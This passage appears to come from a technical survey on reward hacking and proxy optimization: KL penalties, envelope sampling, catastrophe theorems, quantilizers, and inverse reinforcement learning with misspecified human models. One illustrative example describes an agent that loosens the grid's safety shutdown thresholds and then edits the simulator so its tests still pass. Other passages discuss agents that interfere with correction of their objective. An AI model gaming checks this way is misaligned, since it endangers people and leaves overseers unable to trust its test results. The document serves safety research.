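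The case against the KL penalty depends on errors being concentrated in rare outputs. The earlier limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ on the gain in a normally distributed reward also applies to the average of a normally distributed error with mean 0. A normal error with the example's root mean squared error of 0.063 could average at most 0.24 under the policy that always invents, but the actual error averages 2. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, assume normal errors and prove that a KL penalty, which they implement by adding random noise to the scores before picking the highest, reaches the best possible rate of $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\cdot\text{MSE}}$. Heavy-tailed errors and isolated large errors violate this assumption.

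### Clipped KL penalties

Training code usually estimates the KL divergence by averaging $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over sampled outputs. It often clips each of these log ratios to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, because a few extreme values make the estimate noisy. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between the objective that training measures and the true one. Their bound has three parts:

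- a sampling error, which shrinks with more prompts and more outputs per prompt;
- the change-of-measure term $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\cdot\text{MSE}}$;
- $\beta$ times the average amount that clipping removes.

Adding prompts does not reduce the last two terms. Balancing the sampling error against the clipping error gives a rule for choosing $\tau$. With 10,000 prompts, one output each and 95% confidence, the rule clips about 6% of the log ratios, and it clips more with fewer prompts.

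The rule makes the measurement of a given policy more reliable, but clipping also weakens the penalty on the least covered outputs. In the example, the log ratio for always inventing is 6.9. Without clipping, always writing good summaries beats always inventing on the penalized objective when $\beta$ is above 0.16. With clipping at $\tau=2$, $\beta$ must be above 0.77. Tang and colleagues' results are purely theoretical. They bound the error for a given policy but don't predict which policy training will find.

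### Fresh labels where the policy goes

A designer can also have people label outputs of the current policy and retrain the reward model on them, rather than keep the policy near the original data. The relevant MSE is then the error under the current policy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, show why this can work when rewards are bounded by $R$ and the KL penalty has weight $\beta$. A policy covers the optimal policy better as its penalized return gets closer to the optimum, so labels on a good policy's outputs are also informative about the optimal policy. Their algorithm's total regret over $T$ rounds eventually grows only like $\sqrt T$, so the average per round goes to zero. But the constant in their coverage result is about $e^{2R/\beta}$, which is 485 million for $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

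Repeated rounds of labelling and training are expensive. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs experts should label if the designer can correct the proxy only once before training. They prove that the shortfall in the KL-penalized objective is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\times\text{coverage factor}\times\text{variance of the remaining error},$$

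where the variance is taken over the distribution of labelled outputs. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability after training and its probability of being labelled, over all rewards between the corrected proxy and the true reward.

Their method, *envelope sampling*, assumes that the true reward and the corrected proxy both lie within a set distance of the current proxy. For each output, it takes the highest probability that training on any reward within that distance would give, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. The resulting distribution has the smallest worst-case coverage factor. In practice, the designer can sample from a policy trained on the uncorrected proxy and keep the rarer outputs more often, which matters when the proxy overrates several kinds of bad output by different amounts. In the example, eight labeled outputs from the reference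 policy would include an invented summary less than 1% of the time, while almost all outputs from a policy trained on the uncorrected proxy are invented summaries.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on a language model that answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer. The proxy was a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. The model was initially wrong on 3.1% of questions, and optimizing against the judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%. The researchers allowed only two answers per question and computed the trained policy exactly.

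A more realistic test trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete documentation, and it scored notes with invented vital signs too highly. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
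| Labels on ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels from envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage but barely improved on the untrained model. The quality scores came from a language model instead of physicians. Another weakness is the assumption about distance, since a designer who could check it would already know roughly how wrong the proxy is.

### Why benchmark accuracy is a poor predictor

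A typical benchmark for reward models measures how often the model gives the better of two answers a higher score. If the pairs come from the reference policy and one answer in each is truly better, the reward model in the example gets 99.8% right. A benchmark of 1,000 such pairs has a 14% chance of containing no pair that exposes the error. If the reference policy invented something only once in a million requests, the accuracy would rise to 99.9998%, but the policy that maximizes the proxy would be just as bad.

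Suppose a second reward model never overrates invented summaries but wrongly prefers refusing for one request in ten. It is only about 90% accurate, but fully optimizing against it gives a true return of 0.9, compared with 0 for the model that is 99.8% accurate. Accuracy weights each mistake by how often it occurs in the benchmark and ignores its size, whereas optimization raises the probability of the highest-scoring outputs, even if they were rare before. Adding difficult pairs to a benchmark helps only if they include the mistakes that a particular policy will reach, which depend on the reference policy, the penalty and the optimization strength.

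Win rates according to the proxy are also a poor guide to a policy's true reward. Jain and colleagues point out that best-of-n beats a fresh sample from the reference policy on the proxy with probability $n/(n+1)$, while its regret can grow with $n$. A designer can learn more by labelling outputs that score highly after selection or training. In the example, best-of-1,000 picks an invented summary 63% of the time, so ten labels on its answers would almost certainly reveal the error.

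## Whether any proxy is safe under unlimited optimization

Penalties, early stopping and fresh labels either limit optimization or correct the proxy along the way. The argument that a proxy must eventually lead to disaster without them rests on four claims: nobody can write down everything they value, so the proxy is wrong somewhere; a strong enough optimizer finds the outcomes that the proxy overrates; those outcomes are terrible; and nobody corrects the proxy before the optimizer reaches them. The theorem that almost every proxy is hackable does not settle whether disaster follows, because it does not cover where optimization ends up.

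### A proxy that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world whose state $s$ has $L$ attributes that a person values. The true reward $U(s)$ rises with every attribute, but the proxy depends on fewer than $L$ of them. Feasible states satisfy $C(s)\le0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete for limited resources. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

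If optimization converges to a state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest value there (Theorem 1). If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy rewards.

Suppose a website ranks posts. Engagement $x$ and community well-being $y$ compete for users' attention, so $x+y\le0$, where 0 is a typical level of each. The true reward is $10-2^{-x}-2^{-y}$, so each additional unit of either attribute adds half as much reward as the last. The proxy reward is engagement alone.

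| Engagement (proxy) | Well-being | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 5.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | −2 | 5.75 |
| 4 | −4 | −6.1 |
| 10 | −10 | −1,014 |

At the start, extra engagement is worth 16 times as much as the well-being it displaces. The two are worth the same at (0, 0), and after that each trade causes a larger loss than the one before.

Theorem 2 gives the exact condition under which this happens. If the set of feasible states with a true reward of at least $u$ is bounded for every $u$, then optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually takes true reward below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns in every attribute are enough to make these sets bounded, given some regularity conditions. If the true reward were $3x+y$ instead, trading well-being for engagement would keep increasing it indefinitely.

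The theorem needs the proviso as well as the condition. If well-being could not fall below −1, the website would end at (1, −1) with a true reward of 7.5, which is better than where it started. So the theorem applies only if something people value can get much worse than it is now.

### Two remedies in the same model

One remedy is to forbid the agent from changing any omitted attribute. If the designer defines the proxy as the true reward with those attributes held at their current values, the two rewards then agree on every state the agent can reach. However, the agent misses any improvement that requires changing an omitted attribute. The website would be stuck at 5.75, because engagement can rise only if well-being falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is also hard to build an agent that leaves a large and unknown set of things alone.

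The other remedy is to let a person replace the proxy, or switch the agent off, at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because a malicious agent could destroy a great deal of well-being for a small gain in engagement before the first check. The safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* agent, one that gives up an omitted attribute only to raise a rewarded one. If the proxy always covers the attributes that matter most at the margin, small steps by such an agent are guaranteed to raise the true reward.

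For the website, this means rewarding engagement until it reaches 0, which gives the best possible state. But if the agent moves three units between checks, it goes from (−2, 2) to (1, −1), the person changes the proxy to well-being, and the agent returns to (−2, 2). The true reward then alternates between 5.75 and 7.5 until somebody switches the agent off. The remedy therefore limits how fast the agent may change the world, and it relies on a person who can see every attribute and knows what matters most at the moment.

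With more attributes, interactive correction alone can stall before the best state. Combining the two remedies avoids this by having the proxy cover, at each step, only the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value while everything else stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the combined method converges to the best state if $U$ is concave and $C$ is convex, but it requires the assumptions of both remedies.

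### How wrong a proxy has to be

A proxy can respond to every attribute and still be wrong because it is simpler than the true reward. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) relays Neth's objection that the omitted-attribute model ignores such proxies.

In the website example, some such proxies are safe to optimize fully and others are not. The proxy $10-2^{-x}-2^{-y}/16$ gives the well-being term a sixteenth of its proper weight, and full optimization stops at (2, −2), where the true reward is 5.75, no worse than at the start. With the proxy $x+y/16$, engagement rises forever and the result is as ruinous as ignoring well-being. Only the first proxy penalizes each further loss of well-being more heavily as well-being runs low.

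Cross and colleagues ask how much error a designer can tolerate. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if ever stronger optimization drives the expected true value to the lowest value of any state, whatever the starting point and the optimization method. Their simplest model has finitely many states with values between 0 and 1, and training guarantees only that the proxy differs from the true value in at most a fraction $\beta$ of them. If no state has a true value of exactly 1, a catastrophic proxy can satisfy this guarantee whenever $\beta$ allows at least one wrong state.

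Their example is an agent that sets two switches at a railway junction.

| Setting | True value | Catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

This proves that a catastrophic proxy exists, but it doesn't prove that a designer is likely to end up with one. If an error instead replaced the value of one of the four settings, chosen at random, with a random number between 0 and 1, the crash would get the highest value only one time in 40.

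An optimizer is more likely to land on an error in a larger world. With a million states, a best true value of 0.9 and 10,000 random errors of this kind, the state with the highest proxy value is almost certainly one of the errors. But if the errors are unrelated to the true values, that state is a random one, so the damage depends on how bad a random state is.

The risk is smaller in two cases. If people regard $m$ states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy typically needs at least $m+1$ wrong states, because it has to undervalue every perfect state and overvalue a terrible one. And if the proxy's error is small in *every* state, full optimization loses little, as with reward models. But in Cross and colleagues' bounded continuous world, if training limits only how often the proxy's values differ from people's by more than some tolerance, catastrophic proxies exist however strict the limit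 is.

### The 2026 catastrophe theorem

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) centers on whether a random state is bad. In its model, a policy leads to an outcome, such as the full record of the agent's future observations, and the true reward depends only on that outcome. The designer fixes the proxy before anyone knows how the environment works. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

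Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between two baselines, as in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, but the baselines differ from that paper's. The *contemporary value* $V_0$ is the most a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or the true reward. The *primordial value* $\bar V$ is the most a perfectly informed agent can achieve by optimizing a reward unrelated to the true one.

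An uninformed policy is safe because it is incompetent. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which leaves the world about as good as it was. The danger comes from pursuing the wrong goal competently. A superintelligent robot trying to maximize an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to maximize that function, and few arrangements of the world are good for people.

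The theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must carry to avoid catastrophe. Its logic is clearest in a special case. Every outcome is safe with probability $\bar V$, independently of all the others. The environment sorts the outcomes at random into $N$ groups, and only one group turns out to be attainable. The designer doesn't know which, so the proxy's favourite outcome has to be safe in most of the groups. Knowing about one group says nothing about another, so the cost is the same for each, and the total is at least

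$$N\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(V^\dagger\,\|\,\bar V\big)\ \text{bits},$$

where the KL divergence is between two coin flips with those probabilities. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the threshold is 0.5, each group costs about 4 bits, and a million groups cost 4 million bits. The general theorem replaces $N$ with $1/p$, where $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any given outcome. It also adds half a standard deviation to $\bar V$.

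Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent that runs a power grid. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of alternatives in case the first ones prove unattainable. No designer could supply that much. Their example proxy counts outages and rewards passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, which puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

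### How well the assumptions fit real objectives

The terabyte estimate doesn't follow, because the theorem counts the bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, not to describe a particular one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, ten bits can identify one, however long its description is. With a billion groups, the bound is about half a gigabyte, which is far more than 300,000 human comparisons can provide but less than a large reward model can store. The total becomes impractically large only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare.

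They may be, if an outcome is any possible sequence of logs and sensor readings, because nearly all such sequences are gibberish. But the theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. Real reward models violate this assumption, because a model that has learned to give low reward to one kind of gibberish will also give low reward to others.

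Marklund and colleagues model generalization by grouping outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The bound then depends on how easily the agent can reach a cell rather than a single outcome. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That is plausible for narrow cells. But if a cell is as broad as "the grid stays up and nobody has touched the simulator", a capable agent could almost always reach it, and the factor of millions or billions disappears. The strength of the bound therefore depends mainly on how broad the cells of human preference are, which the theorem takes as given.

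The theorem also covers only rewards for outcomes. It does not apply to rewards for actions, as in imitation learning, but an agent trained that way cannot be expected to find a cure for cancer by methods nobody knows. Marklund and colleagues point out that many deployed systems have frozen parameters after a training run that stopped early, and do not explicitly optimize an objective. Whether such systems behave as if they did is an open question.

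### Limiting capability

The same paper contains a more encouraging theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. They start from the best uninformed policies and shift probability towards those with a higher proxy return, under a KL penalty. If the starting policies are not all equally good, then however few bits the proxy may carry, some proxy optimized with some positive strength gives a value above $V_0$.

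The proof uses a proxy that combines a faint copy of the true reward with much stronger noise. As optimization strength increases from zero, true reward initially rises at a rate proportional to the variance of true value among the starting policies, much as the initial rate under softmax weighting depends on the covariance between the two rewards. This guarantees a gain, but the gain may be small. If the starting policies' true values have a standard deviation of 0.01, each unit of optimization strength adds less than 0.0001 at first. The paper's claim that the right constraint "yields valuable outcomes" is therefore somewhat overstated, and the theorem gives no way to find the right strength.

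Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to limit optimization without knowing where the proxy fails. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a *q-quantilizer*, which ranks the actions of a reference distribution by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the reference distribution, so the expected harm, of any kind, is at most $1/q$ times what it was. Among strategies with this guarantee, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward, because it puts as much probability as the limit allows on the best-scoring actions.

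Take the earlier assistant whose reference policy invents a summary for one request in a thousand, where the proxy overrates invented summaries by 2.

| q | Invented summaries | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 0.499 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

A quantilizer's guarantee is only as good as its reference distribution. If ordinary actions carry large risks offset by equally large benefits, the quantilizer may multiply the risks and lose the benefits.

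An agent that makes ten decisions, each with $q=0.1$, can make a particular sequence of ten up to ten billion times as likely. The factor of 10 still holds for the total harm if the harms of separate decisions add up, but it fails if harm comes from a combination of decisions. Applying the cap to the whole sequence restores the factor of 10, but leaves the agent only about 3.3 bits of selection to spread over all ten decisions.

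### Optimizing the worst case

Quantilizers also solve a max-min problem, like the max-min policies for correlated proxies but over a different set of possible rewards. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) writes the true reward as the proxy plus an unknown remainder. The only evidence about the remainder comes from human demonstrations, over which it averages at least $-k$. If the proxy is never below the true reward, a $q$-quantilizer's true return is at least its proxy return minus $k/q$, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

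In the example, $k=0.002$ and the bound equals the true return in every row of the table. A designer who knew $k$ could therefore have chosen $q=0.5$ without seeing the true reward.

The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the proxy never underrating anything. If refusing could have a huge hidden benefit, a huge hidden penalty on summaries would be consistent with the same average, and a quantilizer that stops refusing could lose any amount. Carey proves that if the remainder has no limit in either direction, only plain imitation has a guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or full optimization has the best worst case, and quantilizers in between do worse.

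Carey also tested quantilizers on a car-on-a-hill task, a simulated hopping robot and a pinball game, training them to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations. In all three, fully optimizing the proxy earned high proxy rewards but low true rewards, and the quantilizers beat it. The strictest quantilizer, with $q=0.01$, also clearly beat imitating all the demonstrations on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than this baseline on the other two tasks.

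Pinball was the only one of the three tasks where the theory gave a guarantee. One practical difficulty is the small amount of data, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

### Keeping the objective open to revision

The catastrophe theorem applies to a proxy that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer could instead give feedback while watching the agent act, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from the environment what the designer wants.

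In the special case with a million groups, once the agent knows which group is attainable, the designer would have to judge outcomes in that group alone, which takes about 4 bits instead of 4 million. But the designer would have to judge them before the agent brings one about, from descriptions that the agent may have supplied. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the agent must not interfere with the person's ability to change its objective.

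Evaluation also has to keep pace with what the agent can do. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves, from five assumptions that include limited resources and limited evaluation, that an optimized agent puts too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation leaves out. It adds that the share of quality covered by evaluation falls towards zero as an agent gains tools, because the aspects worth checking multiply with combinations of tools while evaluation grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. Going from ten tools to a hundred, for example, raises the number of pairs from 45 to 4,950.

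Putting too little effort into one aspect of quality is a milder failure than catastrophe, since that aspect may still be better than it was without the agent. The decline in coverage also depends on new combinations of tools continuing to add things to check, and many pairs probably raise no concerns beyond those the separate tools already raise.

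## Inferring rewards from behaviour with a wrong model of people

An agent could also learn what people want by watching what they do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the problem of finding a reward that explains a given policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised it in 2000. According to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to find a reward that makes an artificial agent perform well. Any reward that reproduces the behaviour is enough for imitation, but an agent that has to outperform people or act in new situations needs the reward those people actually have.

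### Three models of behaviour

An IRL algorithm needs a *behavioural model*, a rule that gives the policy a person with a certain reward would follow. The simplest of the three standard models is *optimality*, under which the person takes only the best actions. The other two, *Boltzmann rationality* and *maximum causal entropy*, are the methods that Karwowski and colleagues used to optimize proxies, but here they describe people. In both, the person takes better actions more often, and a larger temperature $\alpha$ makes the behaviour more random. They differ over several steps because a Boltzmann-rational person judges each action as if they would make no mistakes afterwards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a slow direct train and a faster route with several changes. People who know that they sometimes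 miss connections may prefer the direct train, and the entropy model roughly captures this.

Suppose a person has the true rewards from the three-action problem (0 for refusing, 1 for a careful summary and 0.2 for a padded one) and is Boltzmann-rational with $\alpha=0.5$. They refuse 10% of requests, write a careful summary for 75% and a padded one for 15%. An algorithm can recover the differences between rewards from the ratios of these frequencies. For example, 0.5 × ln(0.75/0.10) is about 1, which is the difference in reward between a careful summary and a refusal.

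### Ambiguity

An optimal person would always write a careful summary, so their behaviour shows only that this action is best. Rewards of 0, 1 and 0.2 for the three actions fit that behaviour, and so do rewards of 0.2, 1 and 0. This ambiguity is called *partial identifiability*.

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly how ambiguous the reward remains under each model. Optimal behaviour determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. Behaviour under the other two models determines it up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states, neither of which changes the ranking of policies in that environment. A person who makes random mistakes is more informative than a perfect one, because how often they make each mistake depends on how much reward it loses.

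The remaining ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes. If rewards may depend on the next state, the learned reward can assign any expected value to an action whose consequences have changed. Watching people in several environments or making extra assumptions reduces the ambiguity. The 2026 survey mentions that the ambiguity disappears if the designer knows a policy that earns an expected reward of zero in every state.

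Under misspecification, people do not act as the model assumes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the algorithm's answer is still well defined but may not be the person's own reward. More data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Misspecification would matter less if an algorithm could learn people's biases along with their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it cannot do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward combined with a *planner*, a function that turns rewards into policies and contains all the person's biases. A planner and a reward fit the person's behaviour if the planner, applied to the reward, gives the observed policy.

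Suppose someone always writes padded summaries. Perhaps they value careful ones but take shortcuts when tired. Three much cruder pairs fit equally well:

- a planner that pads whatever the reward is, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that picks the best action, with a reward of 1 for padding and 0 otherwise;
- a planner that picks the worst action, with a reward of −1 for padding and 0 otherwise.

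With the first planner, every possible reward fits the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule any out. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the algorithm knows the policy perfectly, so more observation cannot help. Whatever an agent does, there is some reward that fits the behaviour and under which the agent's regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

Preferring simpler pairs does little to rule out the three crude ones, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. Given any pair that fits, one short extra step, applying the planner to the reward, yields the policy. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the crude pairs, so these are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so a sensible account of someone's values is about as simple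 as one that gives them exactly the opposite values.

This argument reasonably assumes a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account people would endorse is more complex than the crude ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias and because people disagree about what is rational. Even without this conjecture, simplicity is an inadequate guide because it cannot exclude the reversed reward.

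They conclude that the algorithm needs *normative assumptions*, which it cannot get from observation. Assuming that people roughly pursue what they want rules out the third crude pair, and assuming that they want something rules out the first. The second, which treats every mistake as a preference, is harder to rule out. An algorithm that assumes people act optimally always gives this kind of explanation.

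### Which errors a model tolerates

Let $f$ be the assumed model and $g$ the rule people really follow. If their true reward is $R^*$, the algorithm infers a reward $R_h$ with $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ *robust to misspecification* with $g$ if every such $R_h$ is equivalent to $R^*$. They also require that $f$ could have produced the observed behaviour, and that the inferred reward is equivalent to the true one when people do follow $f$. They consider two kinds of equivalence: having the same optimal policies and ranking all policies the same way.

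| Assumed model | Right optimal policies | Right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann rationality | If people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | Only if nothing but the temperature is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | Under a condition with no simple description | Only if nothing but the temperature is wrong |

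The first condition in the Boltzmann row allows the frequencies of the inferior actions to be completely wrong. A wrong temperature is harmless because it only rescales the reward. If the algorithm assumed $\alpha=1$ for the person above, it would infer rewards of 0, 2 and 0.4, which are equivalent to the true ones. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the loss from demonstrations at the wrong temperature grows only quadratically with the mismatch, so small mismatches cause very little loss.

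### A wrong discount factor

Suppose a person can either send a summary immediately for a reward of 1, or spend one step checking the facts for a reward of 0 and then send a corrected summary for a reward of 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, checking first is worth 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so it is the better choice. But this person is short-sighted and acts as if the discount factor were 0.5, which makes checking worth only 0.75 to them. If they are Boltzmann-rational with $\alpha=1$, they send the unchecked summary 56% of the time.

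An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers from these frequencies that sending at once is worth 0.25 more than checking first. If it is given the first two rewards, it solves $1-0.9\,r=0.25$ and gets 0.83 as the reward for a corrected summary. The optimal policy for the inferred reward never checks, and its true return is 1 instead of 1.35. Even an agent that could check instantly would send the unchecked summary, because the inferred reward for a corrected one is lower.

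Skalse and Abate prove that if a model predicts the same behaviour before and after potential shaping, it cannot guarantee the right optimal policies when its discount factor is even slightly wrong, unless actions have no effect on the environment. Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps, scaled by the discount factor so that the changes cancel out. Under a different discount factor they don't fully cancel, and the difference can outweigh the rest of the reward if the amounts moved are large enough.

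They prove the same result for wrong transition probabilities when the model of people predicts the same behaviour before and after redistribution over next states. For example, on a slippery grid, a step to the right lands on the square to the right or on one of its two diagonal neighbours, each with probability ⅓. One reward gives 1 for landing on any of the three, and another gives −1 for the middle square and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1, so if leftward moves earn the opposite amounts, people behave identically under either reward. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first reward favours stepping right and the second penalizes it. Rewards of the form $R(s,a)$ rule out this case because they don't depend on the next state, but shaping still depends on where actions lead.

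All three standard models have both properties.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

These results only distinguish equivalent rewards from the rest, so they don't show how large the errors are. The STARC distances of Skalse and colleagues measure this in three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards differing only by shaping or redistribution. One choice is the shortest such vector.
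2. Divide the result by its length, which removes differences of scale.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

With Euclidean lengths and a factor of ½, the distance between two non-trivial rewards ranges from 0 (same ranking) to 1 (opposite ranking). For rewards of the form $R(s,a)$, it is $\sin(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the projected angle. The two rewards in the three-action problem are 0.46 apart.

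Skalse and colleagues bound worst-case regret, as a share of the range of true returns, above and below by constant multiples of this distance. The constants depend on the environment and can be large. In the environment with the rare goal, rewards 5 degrees apart, or about 0.04 in distance, led to the worst possible policy, so the upper constant there must exceed 20.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for two earlier distances, EPIC and DARD. Estimating the distance by sampling was less accurate. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still put the other rewards in the right order.

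### Small errors and large ones

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* shows that, however close the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are to the real ones, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one in STARC distance. In their first paper on the subject, Skalse and Abate had supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a similar reward. The later paper describes 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards, but by its own formula those are 0.71 apart, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees.

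For example, suppose a person can pay 905 now to receive 1,000 at the next step. The offer is worth −5 with a discount factor of 0.90 and +5 with 0.91. A person who uses 0.90 usually declines. An algorithm that assumes the person uses 0.91 then infers a reward that ranks declining above accepting, even though accepting is better under the true reward at 0.91. A similar offer exists for any two different discount factors.

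Small errors in the observed policy can do as much damage. If someone writes careful summaries 50.1% of the time and pads the rest, a tiny measurement error can reverse their apparent preference. The 2024 paper proves that for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can nearly reverse the inferred reward's ranking of policies. Considering only rewards of a fixed size does not help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping terms.

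### Worst cases and typical data

The STARC distance measures errors against the range of achievable returns. Wrongly declining the offer costs only 5 on payments of about 1,000, but it counts as a complete failure because 5 is the whole range. If no reward exceeds $x$ in size, changing the discount factor from $\gamma_1$ to $\gamma_2$ changes any policy's return by at most

$$\frac{x\,|\gamma_1-\gamma_2|}{(1-\gamma_1)(1-\gamma_2)}.$$

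Under the optimality and Boltzmann models, the best policy for the inferred reward is the one that would be best at the person's own discount factor. Its regret is at most twice this amount, which goes to zero as the two discount factors converge. This bound is compatible with the theorem because a slight error can reverse the ranking of two policies only if the difference between their returns is small compared with $x/(1-\gamma)^2$.

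The bound no longer applies if the designer uses the inferred reward in a new environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives cases in which every policy has infinite worst-case regret, unless the designer limits the size of the rewards considered. Without such a limit, the designer cannot use worst-case regret to choose between policies in these cases.

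Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, compare worst cases with typical data. They first prove, for continuous actions, that any model and any data allow for a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, whose most likely actions are those in the data, and whose true reward is far from the inferred one. In the proof, this person's behaviour has sharp spikes of probability at exactly the observed actions, which is unlikely in real people.

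Their positive result assumes *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, this means that as a reward parameter increases, an action that has become less attractive does not become attractive again. The expected squared error in the reward's parameters is then at most a constant times the average KL divergence between the person's real and modelled behaviour. For a wrong discount factor, they bound this divergence by

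$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}\,|\gamma_1-\gamma_2|}{(1-\gamma_1)(1-\gamma_2)},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With five actions, rewards up to 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.899, this is already about 1, so the bound is very loose.

In their experiments, the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the model of the person improved. One experiment used demonstrations from ten people playing a lunar landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. In each experiment, the algorithm had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, which removes most of the freedom that the worst-case examples depend on. The results are therefore encouraging for narrow tasks but are little evidence about human values in general. Skalse and Abate also object that the theory assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which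 rarely exists, and that it measures error in the reward by the plain distance between parameters.

Smaller errors are common even without adversarial constructions. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality damaged inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one gridworld, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because they never consider a larger one further away. An algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more.

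Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single bad pair of rewards is enough to make a model fail their test. They suggest restricting the test to a set of likely rewards. For example, if only one transition in the environment earns a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so getting it wrong does no harm. If the true reward is in the set with 95% probability, and the algorithm looks for rewards in the set first, robustness on the set guarantees a good result at least 95% of the time. This guarantee depends on the designer's estimate of that probability, which behaviour alone cannot confirm.

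## Which goals a Markov reward can express

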